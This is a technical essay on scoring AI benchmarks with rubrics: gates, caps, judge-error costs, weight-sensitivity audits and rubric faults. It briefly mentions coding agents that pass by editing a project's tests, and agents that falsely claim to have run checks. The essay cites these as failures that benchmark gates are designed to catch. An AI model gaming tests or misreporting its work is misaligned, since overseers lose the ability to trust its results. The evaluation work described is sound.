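A penalty can also be too small. Taking 2 points from B would only produce a tie, and each further split of criterion 3 would require a larger penalty. Penalties suit faults that a response commits. In one example from *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, a response loses points for discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. But a sales report that named no cause would not lose points under a penalty for blaming the wrong one.

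Multiplying group scores stops strength in one group from making up for a zero in another, even when the group with the zero matters less. Report A drops to 0.20 because it meets only one of the five remaining criteria. If other explanations formed a third group, A would score 0 as well.

A separate verdict keeps all the information and changes no scores, but anyone who sorts the reports by total will still see B ranked first.

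### Gates and caps in current benchmarks

In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, a benchmark of 100 programming tasks, each with weighted criteria, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) combine partial credit with both kinds of gate. Failing a "blocker" caps the score, for example at 0.60, and failing what they call a "gate" sets it to zero. One such gate requires the agent to leave the project's tests unchanged, since it could otherwise pass by editing them.

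Blockers lowered the score of 7.8% of the 3,495 runs by seven models, and gates cancelled 2.3%. Without these rules, Claude Opus 5.5, the leader at 67.3%, would have scored 3.7 points more, and GPT-6 Astra, second at 63.7%, would have scored 2.9 more. Vrdoljak and colleagues write that the ranking would not change, but their figures suggest that Grok 4.6 would rise from 32.2% to 35.1%, passing DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 33.6% and Qwen 3.8 Max at 34.7%. The published scores of these three models are too close to separate statistically, so the change of order means little.

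The rule is much harsher in the benchmark by Maloo (2026), in *KWBench*, which has 223 professional tasks where the obvious reading of the situation is wrong. One asks for a performance plan for a disruptive engineer who has already sued a former employer. A conventional plan with subjective goals could help him in court, so one bad goal compromises the whole document. Each task has five mandatory criteria, five "good-to-have" and five "ideal". Failing any mandatory criterion gives a score of 0. Otherwise the score is

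$$0.40+0.35\,\bar g+0.25\,\bar i$$

where $\bar g$ and $\bar i$ are the shares of good-to-have and ideal criteria that the response meets.

The best of 16 models, Claude Opus 4.6, passed the gate on 27.9% of tasks. It averaged 82.6% on those tasks but only 22.6% over all tasks. Where it scored zero, it still met about 60% of the good-to-have criteria, which would have earned points under a plain sum. However, the gate also penalizes failures that aren't essential. Maloo reserves one mandatory criterion per task for routine facts from the source documents, so missing one of these facts can reduce an answer's score to zero even if it shows an understanding of the problem.

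*DeliverBench* (2026) gives its "fatal" criteria a weight of zero and checks them separately, so meeting them earns no points. It also uses negative weights for lesser faults. *UniClawBench* (2026) applies its caps after adding up the points, so a cap can only lower a score.

### When a minimum changes nothing

The consulting benchmark has two rules against serious failures. Its strict score, which runs from 0 to 100, gives half the weight to the task's checks and half to the average of the five expert criteria, but becomes zero if any criterion scores zero. The effect depends heavily on the agent:

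| Agent | Responses with a zero | Average without the rule | Average with the rule | Average loss per cancelled response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 7 of 70 | 61.51 | 61.44 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21 of 70 | 57.15 | 52.56 | 15.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 70 | 50.18 | 38.53 | 28.1 |

The order stays the same, but o3's lead over Claude grows from 11 points to 23. The rule hardly affects o3 because its seven cancelled responses had earned almost no points anyway. Claude's cancelled responses had averaged 28 points each despite a zero, most often for data integrity. The rule treats all five criteria as essential, so a zero for format cancels the score just as invented data does.

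The second is the acceptance rule, which sets minimums for the average (2.5) and the checks and also bans zeros. Only 15.7% of o3's responses and 12.9% of each other model's met it. The ban on zeros rejected no additional responses. Asthana and colleagues keep it as a safeguard against failures not yet in their data, but it can never have any effect. Each of the five criteria has a maximum of 3, so a response with one zero averages at most 12/5, or 2.4, which is already below the minimum.

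In *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital tasks, a run passes if it scores at least 85% overall and no component scores below 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. Dropping the minimum component score would raise the pass rate only from 31.72% to 32.06%, a difference of five runs. The minimum can affect the result because a component with up to a quarter of the weight could score 2 while perfect scores elsewhere kept the total at or above 85%. Before adding a minimum, a rubric's author can check whether any response could meet the other conditions but fail the minimum.

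### Reporting a pass beside the total

*sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) ranks coding agents by how often they pass, and also calculates a score with partial credit. Its 60 tasks have a median of 22 criteria each. Apart from a few for extra credit, the criteria are divided into four levels of severity. An attempt passes only if it fully meets every criterion in the top two levels, about six per task. More than half of these criteria concern something other than whether the code works, so an agent can fail by claiming to have run a check that it never ran. The best of 19 models passed 52.2% of attempts and the worst 9.4%.

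*GDP.xlsx* (2026), which tests work with spreadsheets, goes further and requires a response to meet every criterion, about eleven on average. This prevents small points from offsetting an essential failure, but it also makes a small omission count as much as an essential failure. Neither report A nor report B would pass. *RiskReason* (2026), a finance benchmark with a similar rule, warns that its strict accuracy is not necessarily the same as getting the main financial decision right.

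### What one wrong verdict costs

A gate makes the whole score depend on a verdict that may be wrong. Suppose a correct response meets all twenty equal criteria, and the judge wrongly fails 5% of correct answers on the essential one. If the other verdicts are right, the result is:

| Rule | Score after the wrong verdict | Average score of correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.95 | 0.9975 |
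| Cap at 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Gate that cancels the score | 0 | 0.95 |

The same mistake lowers the score twenty times as much with the cancelling gate as with the plain sum. Averages over many tasks are affected less, provided the judge treats all systems alike. If two systems are right on 60% and 50% of tasks and the judge wrongly fails 5% of each system's correct answers, they pass 57% and 47.5% of tasks, and the better system still wins. But if the judge wrongly failed 20% of the first system's correct answers and none of the second's, the second would win by 50% to 48%.

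Judging errors add up when a response must pass several gates. If each verdict has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a fully correct response passes five gates 77% of the time, six gates 74% and eleven gates 57%. KWBench, sudo L7 and GDP.xlsx have roughly five, six and eleven deciding criteria, respectively. Fewer correct responses would fail if the judge's mistakes were concentrated in a few responses.

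It is hard to say how realistic 5% is. In a test by Heiner and colleagues, three model graders each agreed with a software engineer on 85–86% of verdicts, about as often as two engineers agreed with each other. Some of the disagreements were wrong passes, and the engineer may have been wrong in others, so the rate of wrong failures is probably well below 14%. Maloo used a single judge and has not measured its agreement with anyone. That judge could be wrongly failing many answers even though models score similarly once they get through the gate, which he cites as evidence that the gate isn't just noise. The scores would look the same if the judge failed correct answers at random, because the average of the remaining correct answers would not change.

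Asking the judge again can help, depending on how the author combines the verdicts. If each verdict has an independent 5% chance of being a wrong failure, taking the majority of three would cut that rate to 0.7%, while requiring all three to pass would raise it to 14%. *FrontierChallenge* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, comes close to requiring all three to pass. It averages three judge scores and counts a task as complete only at 99.9 out of 100 or above, so a single failing verdict on any criterion worth more than 0.3 points puts the task below the threshold. Since one model tends to repeat its own mistakes, a different judge or a person is a better choice for the second and third verdicts.

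### When every system fails the essential part

A gate also hides progress. No model passed the gate on 107 of KWBench's 223 tasks, so those tasks can't show which model came closest. In Vrdoljak and colleagues' benchmark, the four weakest models earned full credit on only 1.0% to 3.8% of runs, but their partial-credit scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0% and clearly separated Gemini 3.8 Flash from the other three. The problem is worse in training, because if all the answers to a question score zero, the model has no better answer to learn from.

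A cap preserves differences only among scores below it. Multiplying every failing response's score by 0.4 instead would keep them all below 0.4 and preserve their order. Report B would then score 0.29. Reporting a pass rate beside the partial score avoids choosing between these methods, but the two measures can rank systems differently. In *EverydayBench*, one combination of agent software and model ranked seventeenth by average score and eighth by pass rate.

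### Deciding whether a gate is worth it

Whether a gate improves the ranking of responses depends on how often wrong answers currently outscore right ones. Suppose this happens in a share *f* of pairs with one right and one wrong answer, and the judge is wrong on 5% of gate verdicts in either direction, independently of the other scores. If a tie counts as half a mistake, a gate that cancels the score of a failing response leaves about 0.026 + 0.048*f* of these pairs in the wrong order, which is an improvement once *f* exceeds about 3%.

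However, a gate makes comparisons between two correct answers less reliable. The judge would wrongly fail exactly one of them in 9.5% of pairs, and half the time it would be the better one. A gate therefore makes the most sense where polished wrong answers are common, and the least where nearly every response gets the essential part right.

The criterion should also be one that a judge can check reliably and whose failure makes the work useless or dangerous whatever its other merits. "Concludes that the checkout fault caused the fall" qualifies for the sales report, but "is clearly presented" doesn't. One or two gates are safer than five. If the verdict is doubtful, a cap or a separate pass rate does less damage than a gate. Heiner and colleagues don't show their grader how severe each criterion is, and they store its verdicts before applying any rule, so they can change which criteria count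 as essential without grading the work again.

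## Testing whether scores and rankings survive other reasonable choices

Careful authors can differ on how to split a rubric's criteria, handle overlap, set weights and use gates. An audit recalculates the scores and rankings under those alternatives. Most of it needs no new grading, because the verdicts stay the same and only the arithmetic changes. Readers can therefore audit someone else's ranking if the verdicts are public.

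Statisticians who combine several measures into one ranking of countries face the same problem. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives technical guidelines for building such indices. An earlier Joint Research Centre report (2005) tests these indices with uncertainty analysis and sensitivity analysis. According to the online guide *Sensitivity analysis*, uncertainty analysis estimates how much scores and ranks could vary given the doubtful choices behind them, and sensitivity analysis identifies which choices cause most of that variation.

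### What to measure

An audit should report the largest change in any system's score, a rank correlation between the old and new orders, and the pairs of systems that changed places. If the rank correlation is Kendall's tau (τ) and there are no ties, the share of pairs that changed places is (1 − τ)/2. For example, a tau of 0.61 means that about 20% of pairs changed places.

Rank correlation can stay high even when the winner changes or scores cross a cutoff. Swapping the top two of ten systems leaves Spearman's correlation, the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks, at 0.99. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) sorts jurisdictions into tiers, and ten of them changed tier under an extreme set of weights, although the new ranking had a correlation of 0.957 with the original. If people will use a score to pick a winner or apply a pass mark, auditors should also report whether the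 winner or the passes change.

### Six checks in order

| Check | What to report | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Use equal weights | Each system's score shift, reversed pairs | The order depends on judgments of importance that need defending |
| Draw random weights within a defensible range | Share of draws that each system wins, range of its ranks | The systems are too close for this rubric to rank |
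| Merge and re-split groups | Rank correlation, reversed pairs | A group's weight comes from its number of items |
| Drop each criterion in turn | Largest score shift, reversed pairs | One criterion decides the order, or a criterion has no effect |
| Compare random halves of the rubric | Average rank correlation between halves | There are too few criteria, or they measure different qualities |
| Resample the tasks | Interval for each score, share of resamples that keep each pair's order | There are too few tasks, or the order depends on their mix |

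### Equal weights and the point of reversal

Suppose three systems each write reports on fifty sales problems, and the rubric has two groups of criteria, diagnosis and presentation. The table gives each system's average on each group and its total score at four possible weights for diagnosis.

| System | Diagnosis | Presentation | Total at 30% | Total at 50% | Total at 60% | Total at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
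| X | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.560 | 0.600 | 0.620 | 0.640 |
| Y | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.620 | 0.615 |
| Z | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.570 | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.530 |

If diagnosis carries 70% of the weight, X wins. With equal weights, Y wins. In general, if one system leads by *d* on a group with weight *w* and trails by *e* on the other group, the two tie when *wd* = (1 − *w*)*e*, which gives

$$w=\frac{e}{d+e}$$

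X and Y tie when diagnosis carries 0.15/(0.10 + 0.15), or 60%, of the weight, and X leads only above that. Y leads Z at any weight because it scores higher on both groups of criteria. An author who can defend any diagnosis weight from 50% to 80% should say that X leads Y in only two-thirds of that range.

Recomputing a ranking with equal weights shows how much it depends on the original weights. If the order reverses, the author has to justify those weights, but the reversal doesn't make them wrong. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) gives AI policy a weight of 0.6 and civil society engagement 0.1, so equal weights are a severe test of its country ranks.

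The same calculation applies to a 2025 competition for industrial AI agents, which Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*. Execution counted for 60% of the final score and planning for 40%. The winner scored 57.002 and the runner-up 56.775. The runner-up was 3.52 points better at planning and the winner 2.73 points better at execution, so they would have tied if execution had counted for 56.4% of the score. The organisers considered execution harder and more relevant to real use. That supports giving it more than half the weight, but hardly justifies choosing 60% over 55%, at which the runner-up would have won.

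Rankings were more stable in *ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents turn 1,000 pictures of research diagrams into editable slides. The rubric gives 20 points for text, 30 for diagram structure, 15 for layout, 25 for editability and 10 for visual detail. *ReFigBench* scored ten combinations of model, agent software and workflow, then recalculated the ranking with eleven other sets of weights. The correlation with the original ranking never fell below 0.95. The leader changed only when editability was worth 40 points, though based on the published averages it would change at about 36.

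The study's ranking of systems is stable, but one of its other comparisons depends heavily on how many points editability carries. The agents built slides either by writing code directly or with a specialised toolkit. For the model MiniMax-M3, the two workflows scored the same, apparently because the toolkit's better text and structure made up for its less editable slides. The rubric gives editability 25 points, and the difference between the workflows changes sign at 25.3. At 15 points the toolkit was clearly better, and at 35 it was clearly worse.

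### Random weights

A ranking can hold under one alternative set of weights and reverse under another, so the next step is to draw hundreds of sets at random. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026), which combines four equally weighted measures, drew 200 sets with each weight between 0.1 and 0.5. The lowest rank correlation was 0.931 and the average was 0.964. The paper scaled each set to add up to 1 after drawing it, which can push a weight outside that range. For example, draws of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 become 0.625 and three weights of 0.125. Anyone who needs strict limits should check the weights after scaling.

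A wider test draws weights at random, with every possible combination of positive weights equally likely. *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification* (2026) did this for eight measures, using 5,000 draws from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard choice for weights. This works as a stress test, but many of the draws are hard to defend. With eight measures, the largest weight averages 34%, compared with 12.5% under equal weights. A narrower range of weights is better for testing whether results survive reasonable disagreement.

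The share of draws that each system wins is easier to interpret than an average correlation. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) applied random weights to a leaderboard that averages six benchmarks for 4,576 models. The leader changed in 38% of draws, and the leader under equal weights ranked only 441st on the mathematics benchmark. The leaderboard combines benchmarks rather than rubric criteria, and with so many models there are probably many close rivals at the top. But the result shows how much first place can depend on the weights when the components disagree.

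A thousand draws are enough for most purposes, because the standard error of any system's share of wins is then at most 1.6 percentage points. That share depends on the range of weights the auditor chose, so the range has to appear beside it. For the same reason, a system that wins 90% of the draws doesn't have a 90% chance of being the best.

### Merging, dropping and halving

To test granularity, the auditor can weight all groups equally, then weight all criteria equally, and compare the rankings. Merging atomic criteria also requires only the stored verdicts, since a response meets the merged criterion only if it met every part. Splitting a criterion requires new verdicts, so it makes sense to try it on a sample first.

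*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) measured how much repetition can distort an average by adding four copies of one benchmark at a time to a larger collection. When every benchmark had equal weight, models moved 5.9 places in the ranking on average, and one moved 127. When the known copies shared the weight of the original, the average movement fell to 0.15 places and the largest to 5. A rubric with several paraphrases of one criterion has the same problem and could be corrected the same way, but its author would first have to recognise the paraphrases.

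An auditor can find the criteria that decide the ranking by dropping each one in turn. If removing one criterion reverses the top two systems, a person or another judge should recheck the verdicts on that criterion. The auditor should rescale the remaining weights after each removal, or totals will fall just because fewer points are available.

This check can also expose a criterion that has almost no effect. The industrial competition gave a nominal 10% of each track's score to how closely answers matched a reference in meaning. The other components ran from 0 to 100 and this one from 0 to 1, so it added at most 0.05 points to a track's score. Dropping it changed the winner's margin from 0.227 to 0.230. If the organisers had put it on the same scale as the rest, the runner-up would have won and third and fourth place would have swapped.

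Splitting the rubric into random halves tests whether the ranking depends on which criteria the author happened to write. The auditor ranks the systems with each half, compares the two rankings, and repeats this with new splits perhaps a hundred times. Drawing half the criteria from every group keeps the halves similar in content. Because each half is less reliable than the full rubric, the correlation between their scores understates the full rubric's reliability. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this by estimating that reliability as 2*r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the correlation, so a correlation of 0.60 gives an estimated reliability of 0.75.

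A low correlation between halves is a fault if the criteria are meant to measure one quality. If they measure separate parts of a good report, it may only show that systems have different strengths. Sha and Zhao prove that if two components have a correlation of $\rho$, no weighted total can have a correlation above $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ with both. Among 188 models, two of the leaderboard's benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64, which makes the limit 0.42. Publishing two scores is then better than searching for the right weights. Across all 4,576 models the same two benchmarks had a correlation of about +0.5, so the choice between one score and two also depends on which systems the auditor compares.

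### Resampling the tasks

A ranking that survives every change to the rubric may still depend on a few tasks. To check this, the auditor randomly samples tasks from the benchmark, allowing repeats, until the sample has as many tasks as the benchmark, and then recalculates every system's average on those same tasks. Repeating this a thousand times shows how often each pair of systems keeps its order.

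The industrial competition's rankings were very fragile. Each track had 11 public and 11 hidden scenarios, and a team's score moved in steps of one-eleventh. Changing the result on one hidden planning scenario would move the final score by 1.09 points, nearly five times the winner's margin. On the execution track, the public and hidden scores of 13 teams had a rank correlation of −0.13, statistically indistinguishable from zero. With so few teams and scenarios, the comparison could easily have missed a modest positive correlation, but the public ranking was clearly a poor guide to the hidden one.

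The mix of tasks also weights the overall score. In the consulting benchmark from earlier sections, 13 of the 70 tasks require agents to work out which quantities to calculate. Claude came last overall but averaged 65.0 on these tasks, compared with 46.7 for o3 and 19.5 for Gemini. Based on the published averages, Claude would tie with Gemini overall if such tasks made up 38% of the benchmark instead of 19%.

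### Why the consulting benchmark's weight test is weak

Asthana and colleagues also tested four alternatives to their equal split between each task's checks and the five expert criteria. Three raised the expert criteria's share to 60%, 65% and 75%. The fourth weighted the checks and each criterion by their correlation with acceptance.

| Weights | o3 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% expert criteria | 61.44 | 52.56 | 38.53 |
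| 60% expert criteria | 61.73 | 52.28 | 38.75 |
| 65% expert criteria | 61.87 | 52.14 | 38.86 |
| 75% expert criteria | 62.15 | 51.85 | 39.07 |
| By correlation with acceptance | 60.79 | 51.27 | 38.51 |

No average moved by as much as 1.5 points, and the order held each time. (Three passages in the paper state the reverse order, but its numbers contradict them.)

This is a weak test because three agents form only three pairs, and the neighbouring scores are about 9 and 14 points apart. A random order would match the original one time in six. More agents would probably include some pairs with close scores, whose order changes first.

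No split of the weight between the checks and the expert criteria could have changed the order. Extending the table's straight-line trend gives 60.0, 54.0 and 37.5 for the checks alone, and 62.9, 51.1 and 39.6 for the expert criteria alone, so the order is the same at both ends. Reweighting the five criteria separately is a harder test, and only the fourth alternative does it.

The rule against zeros lowers Claude's score far more than any change of weights does. o3's lead over Gemini isn't statistically clear, so a new set of tasks might well reverse it.

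### Changing several choices at once

Testing one choice at a time can miss combinations that change the results more than each choice does alone. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues varied the weight on execution and the scale of the inactive component together, in 80 settings. The official winner stayed first in only 44% of them, and the average Kendall's tau with the official ranking was 0.61. Like the share of random weightings under which an entry wins, the 44% depends on which settings the team included.

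The test should also vary the formula that combines the scores. A *geometric average* multiplies the components and takes a root, so a weak component lowers the total more than it would in an ordinary average, and a zero makes the total zero. In *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, geometric averages changed ranks the most, particularly when combined with equal weights. In *The Sentience Readiness Index*, using one moved jurisdictions by an average of only 1.13 places. Evaluators can test a rubric's gate in a similar way, by switching it off or turning it into a cap.

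### Nine ways a rubric can fail

A wrong ranking can survive all six checks if the criteria are bad. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* classifies nine faults, based on 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics:

| Fault | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | Words such as "clear" have no stated standard |
| Ungrounded verification | The judge must check facts without an answer, source or procedure |
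| Non-atomic criterion | One item combines several requirements without partial credit |
| Missing criterion | Nothing tests something the task requires |
| Rigid criterion | An item is stricter than the task |
| Redundant criteria | Several items give credit for the same thing |
| Hackable criterion | Length, headings or keywords can earn the points |
| Misaligned criterion | An item tests something the task didn't ask for |
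| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor points can make up for failing the main requirement |

The guide also tests 17 automatic measures of these faults. The measures concern the number of criteria, how relevant and essential simulated experts consider the criteria, and how well the criteria cover the task. The guide compares the measures on 60 expert-written rubrics before and after a model introduces one kind of fault into about half the criteria. It tests miscalibrated weighting separately.

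Redundant criteria raised a redundancy score, which is based on pairs of criteria with very similar wording. No other fault changed this score, but it didn't rise further as the share of duplicated criteria grew, so it can indicate that there are duplicates but not how many. Missing criteria lowered *representativeness*, which compares how the points are distributed with the importance of the task's objectives. Rigid and hackable criteria lowered it by about as much, so a low value doesn't show which fault caused it.

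Compound (non-atomic) criteria are the hardest to detect this way, because merging criteria raised the rubric's weighted relevance, the average rating of how well a criterion serves the task's objectives. The increase was 1.5 standard deviations, and it grew as more criteria were merged. A compound criterion touches more objectives, so it gets a higher rating even though it is harder to judge. Anyone who uses average relevance to choose between rubrics, or to train a model to write them, will therefore favour compound criteria. Reporting the number of criteria beside the average makes this easier to notice.

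The number of criteria was the strongest signal for all three faults. On average, duplication added 7.3 criteria, deletion removed 7.3 and merging removed 3.9. But these differences only reflect how the researchers altered the rubrics, and a rubric author with a single draft has no clean version to compare it with.

The same problem affects the guide's headline result. A simple statistical classifier identified eight kinds of fault with 75.0% accuracy, while a language model asked to name the fault reached 56.7%. But the classifier used the differences between each faulty rubric and its clean original, whereas the model saw only one rubric at a time and also had to recognise rubrics with no fault, so the comparison doesn't show that the measures would beat careful reading in ordinary use.

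### Checking weights against an expert panel

Measures that read only the wording of criteria can't notice bad weights. When the researchers moved points from essential criteria to minor ones, 16 of the 17 measures didn't respond. The guide therefore adds a check called *ordering calibration*. Each member of a panel of *N* experts says whether a criterion is essential. If $n_e$ of them say yes, its *content validity ratio* is

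$$\mathrm{CVR}=\frac{n_e-N/2}{N/2}$$

This ratio runs from −1, when nobody on the panel considers the criterion essential, to 1, when everyone does. Ordering calibration is Spearman's correlation between these ratios and the sizes of the weights. It averaged 0.195 over the 48 expert-written rubrics for which the researchers could calculate it, so the weights only loosely matched the panel's judgments.

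The 10 negative correlations among the 48 are weaker evidence of backward weights than they seem. The guide's test statistics imply that the 48 correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.30, and chance alone would give about 0.27 in rubrics of about 15 criteria (the average size implied by the deletion test). Some of the 10 rubrics may therefore have reasonable weights and an unlucky set of panel votes.

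The check is also better at detecting a problem than at measuring it. Moving a quarter of the total weight to minor criteria lowered the average correlation from 0.19 to −0.52, but moving more hardly changed it, even though the share of points on essential criteria kept falling and failure score retention (how much of its score a response keeps after failing an essential criterion) kept rising. A rubric author can treat a negative correlation as a reason to review the weights with a real specialist, starting with the minor criteria that carry the most points.

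### What a published score should disclose

A reader can repeat these checks only if the publisher provides enough detail. A published rubric score should come with:

- the criteria, their points and groups, and the full formula, including how it treats negative scores, gates and missing verdicts;
- the verdict on every criterion for every response, with the judge's exact version and instructions;
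- who set the weights, for what reason, and whether they had already seen the results;
- the number and mix of tasks, with an interval for each score;
- each group's score, and the effective weights on the responses graded;
- the results of the six checks, including any that changed the order.

Some benchmarks keep their criteria private so that developers can't train models on them. Their publishers can still release group scores, anonymised verdicts and the results of the audit. Readers can use the group scores alone to calculate the group weights at which two systems swap ranks.

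A publisher comparing systems X and Y could usefully write, "X scores 0.640 and Y scores 0.615 when diagnosis has 70% of the weight. X leads only if diagnosis has more than 60%." The publisher should also report how often X stays ahead when the tasks are resampled, because the averages alone can't show that.
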